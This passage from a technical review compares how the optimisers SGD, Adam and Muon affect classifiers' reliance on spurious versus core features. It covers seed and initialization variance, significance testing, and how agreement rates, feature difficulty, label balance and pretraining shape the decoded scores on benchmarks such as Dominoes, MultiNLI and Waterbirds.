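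Tuning is a less likely explanation for the text gaps because they are so large, but architecture could still account for them. The image networks were ResNet-50s, which are convolutional, while the text networks were versions of BERT, a transformer. SGD often trains transformers poorly whether or not the data contain a spurious feature. On CivilComments, SGD was behind on average accuracy too, by 11 points, which suggests that the network had learned the task less well overall. MultiNLI is better evidence for a difference in features, because average accuracy differs by only 1.6 points and worst-group accuracy by 13.

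These four comparisons have no decoded scores, so they test whether Adam does better on the worst group, but not whether this is because its embeddings hold more of the core feature. Decoded scores would be particularly useful for MultiNLI. If the SGD network's decoded worst-group accuracy matched Adam's, the gap would lie mainly in the head, and refitting the head could remove most of it without changing the optimiser.

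### A faint pixel and a bright one

SGD can also do better than other optimisers. Dragutinović and colleagues tested the claim that SGD's simplicity bias makes it worse than Adam and Muon when the data contain a spurious feature. In their digit images with a lit pixel, the digit and the pixel each predict the label perfectly. The network has two convolutional layers and two further layers, and the main runs lasted ten passes through the training images.

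The researchers used three kinds of test image: digits with their usual pixel, digits with no pixel, and digits with the pixel of the digit one lower, so a 7 had the pixel of a 6. On these last, conflicting images, they counted how often the network answered with the digit and how often with the pixel's label.

At the default pixel brightness of 1, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon or Adam on images without the pixel, but Muon overtook SGD when the pixel was brighter. The same reversal occurred when only 95% or 90% of the training images had the pixel. In those runs, all three optimisers were almost perfect on images without the pixel, so the researchers compared them on the conflicting images. SGD did best when the pixel was faint, but a bright pixel reduced its accuracy more than Muon's or Adam's.

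Peak accuracy is an optimistic measure, because finding the peak requires test images without the spurious pixel. On the conflicting images, predictions tended to match the digit after training with SGD and the pixel after training with Muon. Neither tendency depends on peak accuracy, and both persisted in a run ten times as long.

The linear theory that motivated the experiment treats each feature as a component with a strength s. Under a simplified Muon, a component's learned strength at time t is

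min(t², s),

so every component grows at the same speed until it is complete. With strengths of 4 and 1, both components reach 1 at time 1, and the stronger one reaches 4 at time 2. Under gradient descent, a component first goes through a plateau whose length is proportional to 1/s. The weaker component therefore waits four times as long as the stronger one. If the weaker component is spurious, the wait is useful, because the network has time to learn the core feature first.

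But in the linear network, both optimisers eventually learn both components in full, so the theory explains why Muon picks up the pixel sooner but not why the Muon network still favours it at the end. The settings also differed in other ways, such as the weight decay of 0.1 on Muon's weights. Izmailov and colleagues found that weight decay can change how much a network relies on a spurious feature.

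Dragutinović and colleagues treat SGD's simplicity bias as a bias towards strong features, which would explain why it favours a whole digit over a single pixel, even though the pixel is simpler by most definitions. In the Gaussian clusters, x₁ is both simple and strong, so those results can't distinguish a bias towards simple features from a bias towards strong ones.

In the Boolean experiment by Vasudeva and colleagues, the spurious feature is also both simple and strong, like a bright pixel. At λ = 0.9, the spurious coordinate has a correlation of 0.8 with the label. The degree-8 staircase is a majority vote among eight terms, one of which is the first core coordinate. That coordinate's correlation with the label is the probability that its vote decides the result, which is 35/128, or about 0.27. Every other single core coordinate has a much weaker correlation. If strength is what matters,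 SGD should compare better on the same strings at λ = 0.6, where the spurious coordinate's correlation is only 0.2.

In the pixel study, Dragutinović and colleagues also used decoding to test whether the digit feature fades from the network as the pixel takes over. They fitted linear probes to the last hidden layer throughout training. The probes had perfect accuracy for both the digit and the pixel, with SGD and with Muon. The researchers conclude that both features stay present and that only their relative strength changes.

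If so, the two optimisers' networks are trained versions of networks A and B from earlier, and DCC and DSC would give no reason to prefer either optimiser.

How far the probes support this depends on their training images. In the conflicting images, the pixel always belongs to the digit one lower, so each feature determines the other. A probe fitted to those images could predict the digit from the pixel alone, by learning that the pixel for a 6 appears in images of a 7. Perfect accuracy would then show only that at least one of the features is present. Fitting the probes to images that pair digits and pixels at random, the ten-class equivalent of group-balanced data, would rule this out.

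### Muon on corrupted images and new tasks

Ruan and colleagues judge Muon much more favourably, but they test a different kind of shift. They trained networks on ImageNet and measured their accuracy on images with added noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortions. These corruptions make images harder to recognise but don't reverse any association between a spurious feature and the label. They also froze the networks and fitted new linear heads for four other tasks, including recognising car models.

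They tuned the optimisers more evenly. For the convolutional network, ResNet-18, they tried the same 15 learning rates with each optimiser and chose among them by accuracy on ordinary validation images. For the transformer, ViT-S, they varied both learning rate and weight decay. The results are averages over three seeds.

| | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, corrupted images | 31.9% | 28.5% | 32.2% |
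| ViT-S, corrupted images | 49.2% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| ResNet-18, new head for cars | 52.5% | 49.2% | 53.0% |
| ViT-S, new head for cars | 40.4% | 44.8% | 46.4% |

Muon has the best result in every row, although its lead over SGD on ResNet-18 is small. SGD beats Adam on the convolutional network but loses to it on the transformer. The four benchmarks show a similar pattern, as both of Adam's clear wins there were on a transformer. The comparison here has no designated spurious feature, so the type of network may account for part of Adam's advantage on MultiNLI and CivilComments.

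Fitting new heads for cars closely resembles computing the decoded core score, because both measure what a linear head can recover from a frozen embedding. The results show that Muon's embeddings are useful for labels the network never trained on. But a head fitted to predict the car model can use any helpful property of the photograph, so the results don't separate core features from spurious ones.

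The layer-by-layer probes in this study call for similar caution, because Ruan and colleagues fitted each probe to reproduce the network's own final scores rather than the true labels. Each probe therefore measures how well a linear map can predict the network's answer from that layer. At the last layer, they used the network's own head instead of a separate probe. For ViT-S, the average margin there was 3.29 with Muon, 3.13 with Adam and 2.74 with SGD.

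Margins also depend on the scale of a network's output scores. Doubling all the scores doubles every margin without changing any prediction, so the difference between 3.29 and 3.13 could come partly from larger scores. The accuracies on corrupted images are better evidence of robustness because rescaling can't change them.

Ruan and colleagues link Muon's success to more varied embeddings. Their measure, the effective rank, estimates how many directions the embeddings of different examples use. Averaged over the layers of ViT-S, it was 6.9 with Muon, 3.4 with SGD and 1.9 with Adam. This ordering fits Muon's results, but it doesn't explain why Adam beat SGD on the same network, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Adam generally learns richer features than SGD.

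They support the link with a theorem about a linear classifier whose classes come in groups, such as breeds of dog within a larger set of animals. Each input has one component that its whole group shares, with strength a, and one that is specific to its class, with strength b. With n classes in each group, the network's separation between groups exceeds its separation within them by a factor of

√(1 + a²n/b²) with Muon and 1 + an/b with Adam.

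For equal strengths and ten breeds, the factors are about 3.3 and 11. Muon learns the two components more evenly, which gives it larger margins at the same training loss. Gradient descent also learns them less evenly than Muon, unless training continues to an extremely low loss.

Other work also attributes differences between optimisers to balanced learning. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared Muon and Adam on a knowledge task in which some classes were much rarer than others. Both did well on the common classes, but Muon did better on the rare ones. The title of *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* (2024) makes the same connection for sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights around which the loss stays low.

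Minority groups are also rare, so an optimiser that learns more from rare examples could help with them. But in both the theorem about groups and breeds and the Gaussian clusters, every component legitimately predicts the label, so learning the components evenly can only add useful information. The lit pixel is a spurious component, and an optimiser that learns components evenly will learn it along with the digit.

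## How far the scores move with the random seed and the starting weights

The comparison of SGD and Adam on Boolean strings used five networks per optimiser, and the networks in each set of five did not all score alike. Decoded scores can change for three reasons even when the optimiser and the dataset stay the same:

- **Scoring sample.** Researchers score each decoder on a limited number of examples, so the result depends partly on which examples they happen to draw.
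- **Random seed.** The seed is the number that sets off a program's random-number generator. It can fix the exact starting weights and the order of the training examples.
- **Starting-weight scheme.** This is the rule for drawing the starting weights, for instance from a wide or a narrow range. It is the same for every seed.

Averaging over many seeds reduces the effect of the first two but not the third, because every network in the average started under the same rule.

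### Error from the scoring sample

Each scoring example contributes +1 if the decoder is right and −1 if it is wrong. If the true correlation is r, these contributions have a variance of 1 − r², so with N examples the standard error of the score is

√((1 − r²) / N).

At a correlation of 0.51, this is 0.019 with 2,000 examples and 0.002 with 200,000, so on Boolean data using more examples can bring it close to zero.

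The formula treats the decoder as fixed. A decoder fitted to a different 2,000 strings would have slightly different weights. Refitting the decoder several times to the same frozen network would measure that effect.

Variances from independent sources add. If scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the scoring sample contributes a standard deviation of 0.02, then differences between the networks contribute √(0.20² − 0.02²) ≈ 0.199. Scoring each network on more strings would hardly narrow the spread.

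### Four ways to start the same network

Vasudeva and colleagues repeated their Boolean experiment with four schemes for the starting weights. The default scheme in the software library PyTorch draws each weight uniformly between −1/√m and 1/√m, where m is the number of inputs to the layer. The other three draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation α√(2/m), where α is 0.01, 0.1 or 1. The main results use α = 1. The table below orders the schemes from the smallest starting weights to the largest, with the uniform scheme between α = 0.1 and α = 1 because its standard deviation matches an α of about 0.41. It compares the optimisers at the lowest training loss that both reached.

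| Starting weights | SGD: test accuracy | SGD: DCC | SGD: DSC | Adam: test accuracy | Adam: DCC | Adam: DSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, α = 0.01 | 95.0% ± 0.7 | 0.75 ± 0.03 | 0.95 ± 0.04 | 98.1% ± 0.3 | 0.89 ± 0.01 | 0.40 ± 0.02 |
| Normal, α = 0.1 | 96.1% ± 1.4 | 0.79 ± 0.07 | 0.77 ± 0.20 | 97.8% ± 0.8 | 0.87 ± 0.03 | 0.42 ± 0.08 |
| Uniform | 95.6% ± 2.1 | 0.75 ± 0.09 | 0.54 ± 0.15 | 97.3% ± 0.6 | 0.84 ± 0.03 | 0.42 ± 0.07 |
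| Normal, α = 1 | 89.6% ± 1.9 | 0.51 ± 0.08 | 0.78 ± 0.08 | 97.9% ± 0.7 | 0.87 ± 0.03 | 0.36 ± 0.06 |

The SGD results in the first and third rows have the same DCC and differ by less than a point in test accuracy, but the DSC is 0.95 in one row and 0.54 in the other. That gap of 0.41 is about as large as the 0.42 gap between SGD and Adam under the main scheme. It persists at the end of training, when the two DSCs are 0.95 and 0.49. So a single DSC reported for SGD could be almost anywhere between 0.5 and 0.95, depending on how the network was initialized.

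As the starting weights get larger, SGD's DSC falls from 0.95 to 0.54 and then rises to 0.78, so the size of the weights doesn't explain the pattern in any simple way. Adam's scores depend much less on the initialization scheme, with DSC staying between 0.36 and 0.42 and DCC between 0.84 and 0.89.

The main scheme is also where SGD trails Adam by the most on the core feature. The gap in DCC is 0.36 under that scheme and between 0.08 and 0.14 under the other three. The gap in test accuracy is 8.3 points under the main scheme and 1.7 points under PyTorch's default. Adam is ahead in all four rows, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

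A large difference in DSC also needn't mean a difference in reliance. If the features agreed in 90% of the test strings and the fitted decoders were close to the best possible, then by the earlier reasoning about test accuracy and DCC, the output spurious correlation, S, was between about 0.19 and 0.50 for SGD with the smallest starting weights, and between about 0.20 and 0.44 for SGD with uniform ones. These ranges are almost the same, so both sets of networks may have relied on the spurious feature equally, although one set encoded it almost perfectly and the other did not.

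### What the ± stands for

The captions of these tables state that the scores are averages over five seeds but don't define the number after the ±. It could be a standard deviation, which describes how much the scores of single networks differ, or a standard error, which describes the uncertainty of their average and is smaller by a factor of √5. Readers need to know which it is to judge whether a gap could be due to the choice of seeds.

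The same paper's results on Dominoes suggest that its ± values there are standard deviations, and presumably the Boolean tables follow the same convention. The Dominoes results include worst-group accuracies of 0.20% ± 0.28 and 0.41% ± 0.55. Accuracies can't be negative, and the standard error of an average of non-negative numbers can't exceed the average. (The two are equal when one number is positive and the rest are zero.) The ± values on Dominoes therefore can't be standard errors.

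### Whether five seeds are enough

Under uniform starting weights, the final DSC was 0.49 ± 0.20 for SGD and 0.31 ± 0.09 for Adam. The difference is 0.18, and its standard error is

√(0.20²/5 + 0.09²/5) ≈ 0.10.

The difference is thus about 1.8 standard errors. With so few networks, and with a larger spread in one set than in the other, it would have to be about 2.5 standard errors to reach the usual 5% level of significance (by Welch's version of the t-test). The same calculation for all four schemes gives these results:

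| Starting weights | SGD, final DSC | Adam, final DSC | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, α = 0.01 | 0.95 ± 0.04 | 0.30 ± 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.56 to 0.74 |
| Normal, α = 0.1 | 0.76 ± 0.22 | 0.36 ± 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.13 to 0.67 |
| Uniform | 0.49 ± 0.20 | 0.31 ± 0.09 | 0.18 | −0.06 to 0.42 |
| Normal, α = 1 | 0.81 ± 0.10 | 0.20 ± 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.48 to 0.74 |

Under the main initialization scheme, the gap is more than ten standard errors, so the choice of seeds can't plausibly explain it. Under PyTorch's default initialization, the data are consistent with either a large advantage for Adam or none. This would still be true if the ± were the half-width of a 95% confidence interval, because the standard error of the difference would still be between 0.08 and 0.11.

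The difference in final DCC between SGD and Adam is clearer under the default scheme, where SGD reaches 0.75 ± 0.13 and Adam 0.94 ± 0.04. The interval for the difference runs from about 0.03 to 0.35. At the matched loss, however, neither the core gap nor the spurious gap is significant under this scheme.

These intervals are rough because they assume that scores are roughly normally distributed across seeds, and because a standard deviation estimated from five networks is imprecise. Even with normal data, the true standard deviation could be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

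If the true difference under uniform starting weights is 0.18 and the spreads are as reported, an experiment would need more seeds, about a dozen or slightly more per optimiser, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Pairing each SGD network with an Adam network that started from the same weights might reduce that number, because averaging the differences within pairs cancels out any effect that the starting weights have on both networks.

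The spread across seeds also depends on the setting, so a spread measured in one setting can't be reused in another. On Dominoes with 99% agreement, the decoded worst-group accuracy of an 18-layer residual network was 60.4% ± 7.1 after training with SGD and 71.4% ± 1.7 after training with Adam. At 95% agreement, the standard deviations were 0.6 for SGD and 0.2 for Adam. A 34-layer network also had a larger spread with SGD than with Adam, and a larger spread at 99% than at 95%. The spread is probably larger at 99% because very few training images show the core feature in conflict with the spurious one, so the score depends more on how each network happens to learn from them.

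### Runs that succeed or fail

When Qiu and colleagues repeated their parity experiments, the results varied widely if both λ and the degree of the spurious parity were high. With a limited training set, such as 20,000 strings, many networks ended with a low core correlation, and the final result depended heavily on the random starting weights. Networks with an unlimited supply of strings eventually learned the core feature. A standard deviation may summarize the varied parity results poorly, since it works well when most scores lie near the average. The staircase experiments gave stable results from run to run.

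This is probably because parity, unlike a staircase, has no partial solutions for a network to build on. A network's core correlation can therefore stay near 0 for a long time and then rise quickly. If the training strings run out before that happens, the network may lower its loss by memorising them instead.

Part of Qiu and colleagues' theory shows how the random starting weights can affect what a network learns. In a simplified setting where all starting weights are +1 or −1, a neuron is useful for learning a parity of degree s only if its weights on those s coordinates have one particular pattern of signs, which has a probability of 1 in 2ˢ. For a spurious parity of degree 4, about 6 neurons out of 100 would have the right pattern, and almost every network of 100 neurons would have at least one. For a core parity of degree 10, the probability is 1 in 1,024, so only about 9% of such networks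 would have one. Real training is less strict because it keeps adjusting the hidden weights, so a neuron that starts with the wrong pattern can still become useful. But the calculation makes it plausible that learning the harder feature depends more on luck.

Suppose that six of ten networks trained with the same method reach a core correlation of 1 and the other four stay at 0. The average is 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.52, but no network scores near 0.6. On balanced data, six networks are always right and four do no better than chance. If all ten networks scored 0.6, the average would be the same, but each would be right 80% of the time. Someone who plans to train and use one network can't tell from the average alone that this method fails 40% of the time.

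Averages of two scores can also hide how the scores are related across networks. If the mean DCC and the mean DSC are both 0.5, every network may encode both features moderately well, or half the networks may encode only the core feature and the other half only the spurious one.

The published summaries don't show how the scores are distributed across individual runs. SGD's final DSC of 0.76 ± 0.22, with α = 0.1, could come from four networks at 0.86 and one at 0.37, or from three at 0.92 and two at 0.52. Vasudeva and colleagues plot the five individual runs for their main scheme, and similar plots for the other schemes would show which kind of distribution they have.

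Five or ten networks are few enough to plot individually, with DCC on one axis and DSC on the other. If the points form two clusters, researchers can report the share of networks and the average scores in each cluster. They should fix any threshold for "success" before looking at the results, since a threshold chosen to suit the results can make two methods look different when they are not.

Comparing the share of seeds that succeed takes more runs than comparing average scores. For example, if two optimisers were equally good, a gap at least as large as four successes in five seeds against one in five would still arise by chance about 21% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, given five successes in total).

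### Seeds and generalisation without a decoder

Networks' own predictions also vary with the seed, so the differences between seeds aren't just a by-product of fitting decoders. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights, varying only the starting weights of the head and the order of the training examples.

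The networks had similar accuracy on ordinary test sentences, between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on sentence pairs where a common shortcut fails, which is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this one, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

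An average over five of these networks could have been very different with another five seeds. Refitting all 100 heads on examples where the shortcut is useless would help to show whether the seeds changed the embeddings or only the heads.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues found the same kind of variation in other fields, including medical imaging. Networks that differed only in their seed did equally well on ordinary test data but behaved differently when the test conditions changed, such as on eye scans from a type of camera absent from the training data. The paper calls this underspecification, meaning that the training data and the usual test don't determine which of many equally accurate solutions a network will learn.

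In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained networks with many different seeds on artificial tasks that required them to handle longer sequences than they had seen in training. The distribution of performance across seeds could have two separate peaks. They argue that some apparently sudden improvements in larger models come from a gradual change in the probability that a run succeeds. Averages could similarly mislead a comparison of optimisers. If one optimiser only succeeds more often, its higher average could make it look as if all of its networks had learned the core feature a little better.

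## How dataset design shapes the scores

The scores depend on the dataset's design as well as on seeds and starting weights. The designer chooses how often the two features agree, how hard each one is to learn and how common each label is. Some of these choices change the decoded scores more than switching from SGD to Adam does.

### Agreement rate

Qiu and colleagues calculate how much more slowly a network learns the core feature once it has learned the spurious one. If one part of the network has learned the spurious feature to its best strength, log(λ/(1 − λ)), and the rest still outputs almost nothing, the network gives the correct label a probability of λ on majority examples and 1 − λ on minority examples.

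Each example pushes on the weights in proportion to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label. That is 1 − λ for a majority example and λ for a minority one. Multiplying by each kind's share of the data gives a total push of

λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ).

If the features had no association, the network would start at 50% on every example and the total push would be 1/2. The association therefore scales the gradient for the core feature by 4λ(1 − λ).

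| Agreement rate λ | 4λ(1 − λ) | Learning time, if it grows as the gradient shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 1.04 times normal |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.6 times |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 2.8 times |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 5.3 times |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 25 times |

The last column overstates the total delay, because the slowdown eases as the core feature gets stronger. Qiu and colleagues' formula for this later stage implies that the factor rises towards 2√(λ(1 − λ)), which is 0.6 at λ = 0.9 and 0.2 at λ = 0.99.

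They counted the epochs a network needed to reach a core correlation of 0.95 on a constant supply of new strings. The agreement rate made little difference up to about 0.8, but above that the number of epochs rose sharply. They suggest two reasons. The spurious feature may give a stronger signal than the core feature at the start of training only if the agreement rate is high enough, and the spurious feature may also be harder to unlearn when the rate is high.

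The paper doesn't check the first reason, but its formulas allow a rough check. For strings of 21 coordinates and a core parity of degree 10, a spurious parity of degree 8 has the stronger starting signal once λ passes 0.82, close to the observed threshold. But a spurious parity of degree 4, as in the main experiments, has the stronger signal once λ passes 0.52. In that case, the steep rise in the last column of the table seems a better explanation.

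Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a similar condition for a simplified model of network training. The network learns the spurious feature faster at first if

β_s(2λ − 1) > β_c,

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features. At λ = 0.6 the spurious feature has to be more than five times as strong as the core feature, while at λ = 0.9 it needs to be only 1.25 times as strong. Fazla and Hashemi deliberately leave "strength" without a strict definition, so one can't use the condition to predict what will happen on a given dataset. It does show why an agreement rate that is harmless with one pair of features can cause trouble with another.

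With unlimited data and time, a slower start needn't matter. Most datasets are limited, though, and there a higher agreement rate lowers the core score. Vasudeva and colleagues measured decoded worst-group accuracy on Dominoes at two rates, with residual networks of 18 and 34 layers:

| | SGD, λ = 0.95 | SGD, λ = 0.99 | Adam, λ = 0.95 | Adam, λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 71.0% | 60.4% | 84.7% | 71.4% |
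| 34 layers | 59.3% | 47.6% | 82.7% | 69.1% |

In 18-layer networks, Adam at λ = 0.99 does about as well as SGD at λ = 0.95. Comparing two papers that used different agreement rates could therefore easily hide the effect of the optimiser, or create the appearance of one.

Adam lost more points than SGD at the high λ (13 to 14, compared with 11 to 12), even though the factor 4λ(1 − λ) changes only the size of the core gradient, and Adam largely cancels out size. This is probably because the number of minority images also fell to a fifth, and changing the optimiser can't make up for missing examples.

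### How hard each feature is

Simpler spurious features delay core learning for longer because the network learns them sooner, which makes the core gradient shrink sooner. Qiu and colleagues found that even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core feature caused some delay. On a limited dataset, slower learning also meant a worse final result. They saw the same pattern on Dominoes at λ = 0.95, where they replaced the 0s and 1s with 7s and 9s, and then with dresses and coats. Final performance suffered less when the spurious half of the image was harder.

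*Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) reports similar evidence from SpuCoSun, a four-class image dataset built in two versions. Networks learn the spurious feature before the core feature in both versions, but they learn it earlier in the fast version than in the slow one. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 21.9% in the fast version and 29.3% in the slow one. Refitting the heads on group-balanced data raised these figures to 68.2% and 67.3%, which are nearly equal. The complexity of the spurious feature changed how much the networks relied on it, but hardly changed the worst-group accuracy that a new head could reach using the embedding.

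The difficulty of the core feature can matter far more. Vasudeva and colleagues repeated their Boolean experiment with a core staircase of degree 9 instead of 8 and one fewer irrelevant coordinate. Both versions in this table have uniform starting weights and compare the optimisers at matched training loss.

| | SGD, degree 8 | SGD, degree 9 | Adam, degree 8 | Adam, degree 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
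| Test accuracy | 95.6% ± 2.1 | 83.5% ± 0.9 | 97.3% ± 0.6 | 94.2% ± 1.5 |
| DCC | 0.75 ± 0.09 | 0.23 ± 0.03 | 0.84 ± 0.03 | 0.70 ± 0.06 |
| DSC | 0.54 ± 0.15 | 0.74 ± 0.02 | 0.42 ± 0.07 | 0.51 ± 0.05 |

Adding one core coordinate, which raised the degree from 8 to 9, widened the gap in DCC between the two optimisers from 0.09 to 0.47. At degree 8, five seeds per optimiser weren't enough to tell the two apart, while at degree 9 the gap is about 16 standard errors. Like the reversal between SGD and Muon when the lit pixel became brighter, this makes it hard to credit an optimiser with a single advantage that holds across datasets.

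Memorisation again seems the most likely reason that one more core coordinate made so much difference to SGD, since test accuracy at degree 9 is well below the 90% that the spurious coordinate alone would give. The core coordinates have 256 possible patterns at degree 8 and 512 at degree 9, so each pattern appeared about four times among the 1,000 or so conflicting training strings at degree 8, but only about twice at degree 9. Repeating the degree-9 experiment with 20,000 strings would help to show whether the problem was too few examples or the difficulty of the staircase itself.

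A core feature that is hard to learn also limits the core score a network can be expected to reach. Qiu and colleagues built a harder Dominoes dataset, where the core feature is cat or dog and the spurious feature is car or truck. At λ = 0.95, the network's own core correlation was 0.375, and refitting the head on balanced data raised it to 0.55. A network trained from scratch with no association between the features (λ = 0.5) reached only 0.70, so most of the gap between 0.55 and a perfect score of 1 comes from the difficulty of telling cats from dogs. A core score is much easier to interpret when it is reported alongside the score of the same kind of network trained at λ = 0.5.

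### Label balance and easy baselines

Going from degree 8 to degree 9 changed something else as well, the balance of the labels. On random strings, the d terms of a threshold staircase vote like independent coin flips, so with an even d they tie with probability

C(d, d/2) / 2ᵈ,

where C(d, d/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the terms. Because ties count as +1, this is also the score for always answering +1. It gives the baseline of 0.27 already mentioned for degree 8, and one of 0.21 for degree 14.

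If d is odd, a constant answer scores 0, but the first coordinate alone is still an easy partial answer. At degree 9 its correlation with the label is 0.27, the same as at degree 8. The baselines below were calculated from the definition of the staircase and don't appear in either paper's results.

| Degree | Use | Strings labelled +1 | Score for always answering +1 | Score for the first coordinate alone |
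|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Spurious feature, Qiu and colleagues | 50% | 0 | 0.31 |
| 8 | Core feature, Vasudeva and colleagues | 64% | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 9 | Harder core feature, Vasudeva and colleagues | 50% | 0 | 0.27 |
| 14 | Core feature, Qiu and colleagues | 60% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

At degree 9, SGD's DCC of 0.23 is below the 0.27 that one raw input coordinate would give, and it may not be far above an untrained network's score. By the earlier rough calculation, a decoder can read a single coordinate from 20 random numbers with a correlation of about 0.59. Reading the first core coordinate that well would give a DCC of about 0.59 × 0.27 = 0.16. So a linear decoder could recover hardly any of the staircase from the SGD networks at degree 9, whereas Adam's DCC of 0.70 is far above both baselines.

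The simplest correction for a new experiment is to choose an odd degree. With an even degree, one can draw equal numbers of +1 and −1 strings, both for fitting the decoder and for scoring it. (Random strings are balanced only in the sense that the two features agree half the time.) The score then becomes

accuracy on +1 strings + accuracy on −1 strings − 1,

and a constant answer gets 0. For example, a degree-8 decoder that is right on 80% of the +1 strings and 70% of the −1 strings has a score of 0.53 on random strings and 0.50 on label-balanced ones. Nobody can apply this to the published averages, because it needs the accuracy for each label separately.

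Balancing the labels doesn't remove the baseline set by the first coordinate, which alone would still score about 0.30 at degree 8. One can detect this and any other easy linear rule by fitting the same logistic regression directly to the input strings and reporting its score beside the network's.

### Pretrained networks

A network pretrained on ImageNet may have a high decoded core score before it is trained on the dataset being studied, as Kirichenko and colleagues showed on Waterbirds. In that case, a high score after training reflects what the network learned in pretraining, not what it learned from the new dataset.

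Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, an earlier version of the SpuCoSun paper, compare more methods on that dataset. They ran each one from pretrained weights and from random ones, and averaged over three runs:

| | Worst group, pretrained | Worst group, random start |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, three variants | 65.7% to 80.1% | 10.3% to 23.5% |
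| Group DRO | 85.7% | 50.7% |
| Refitted head (DFR) | 90.6% | 50.8% |

The last row is decoded worst-group accuracy, which drops by 40 points when only the starting weights change. With two classes, random guessing would get 50% in every group. Joshi and colleagues argue that, with pretrained networks, one can't tell whether a method taught the network the core feature or only gave more weight to features learned in pretraining.

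Pretraining also weakens the effects of the other design choices. On Dominoes, Qiu and colleagues found that the agreement rate and the complexity of the spurious feature had little effect on pretrained networks, whose output spurious correlation stayed low throughout training. Both choices did affect networks with random starting weights. The results on Boolean strings, where every network starts from random weights, may therefore be a poor guide to fine-tuning pretrained networks.

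Vasudeva and colleagues trained their Dominoes networks from random weights, and Adam's decoded worst-group accuracy was 11 to 23 points higher than SGD's. Their Waterbirds and CelebA networks started from ImageNet weights, and there Adam's worst-group accuracy was hardly higher. Perhaps the pretrained embedding already encoded the core feature well enough that the choice of optimiser made little difference. Pretraining can't be the full explanation, though, because BERT is also pretrained and the gaps on the text datasets were large. Retraining the image networks from random weights, or decoding both features before and after fine-tuning, would test the idea.

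### Overlapping features in text

In MultiNLI, negation is partly a component of the core feature. Qiu and colleagues describe the same kind of overlap in CivilComments and add that even human annotators can find the labels in both datasets ambiguous.

Ambiguous labels affect the core decoder because it has to predict the recorded label, as nobody has a separate record of the core feature. If annotators had given the wrong label to 10% of the comments in CivilComments, a decoder that read toxicity perfectly would score 0.8, and a worse decoder on cleaner data could get the same score.

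The overlap affects the spurious decoder too. To detect that "the doctor never arrived" contradicts "the doctor arrived", a network has to represent the word "never". A network that does the task well should therefore have a high decoded score for negation, and a low score might be a bad sign. Similarly, a comment in CivilComments is sometimes toxic because of what it says about the group it mentions. A high DCC and a low DSC are a sensible goal on Dominoes, since no one needs the digit to recognise a truck, but they would be a strange goal on these text datasets.

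### Whether the benchmarks agree

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the standard datasets do not all measure the same weakness, which makes these differences in design matter more. A method that does well on one dataset may do poorly on another. The paper used published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods to compare the rankings from different datasets. Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly. Waterbirds and NICO++, another photograph collection, tended to disagree, and the best method on Waterbirds, DFR, was the second worst on NICO++. DFR is the refitted head on which decoded worst-group accuracy is based.

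They propose three tests of a benchmark. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should rank methods in much the same way as other benchmarks of similar difficulty. For the last test they need a measure of difficulty, which they call K:

K = log [ P(labels of the worst group | reweighted network) / P(labels of the worst group | ordinary network) ].

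The reweighted network is the same network trained with more weight on the rarer groups. A high K means reweighting helps a lot with the worst group, so the spurious feature accounts for much of the task's difficulty. K depends on how often the features go together and on how hard each one is for the network to learn. In checks on altered versions of Waterbirds, K rose with the agreement rate. It also rose when the researchers added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds.

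K was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, 1.00 for CivilComments and −0.15 for MultiNLI. MultiNLI passed the first two tests but failed the third, since its agreement with other benchmarks was unrelated to how close they were in K. This failure counts less against MultiNLI than it seems to, because Bell and colleagues note that K values from ResNet and BERT aren't comparable, and all the benchmarks MultiNLI was compared with, except CivilComments, were image datasets.

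The negative K is more troubling because it involves no comparison with other datasets. It means the reweighted network predicted the worst group's labels slightly less well than the ordinary one. If negation isn't the main reason the worst group is hard, something else may explain part of the 13-point gap between SGD and Adam on MultiNLI, which looked like the best evidence on natural data that the optimisers learn different features. Negation probably still plays some role, since Kirichenko and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 9 points just by refitting the head on balanced data.

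Other critics object to how narrow the usual datasets are. Joshi and colleagues point out that Waterbirds and CelebA have only two classes, four groups and a spurious feature that networks learn very early. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) also argues that existing benchmarks cover few spurious features and assume that researchers know the groups in advance. Its benchmark tests large vision-language models in more general settings, and the best model tested reached 37.9%. Such a benchmark is meant to avoid relying on advance knowledge, but decoded scores depend on it because they need a label for each feature.

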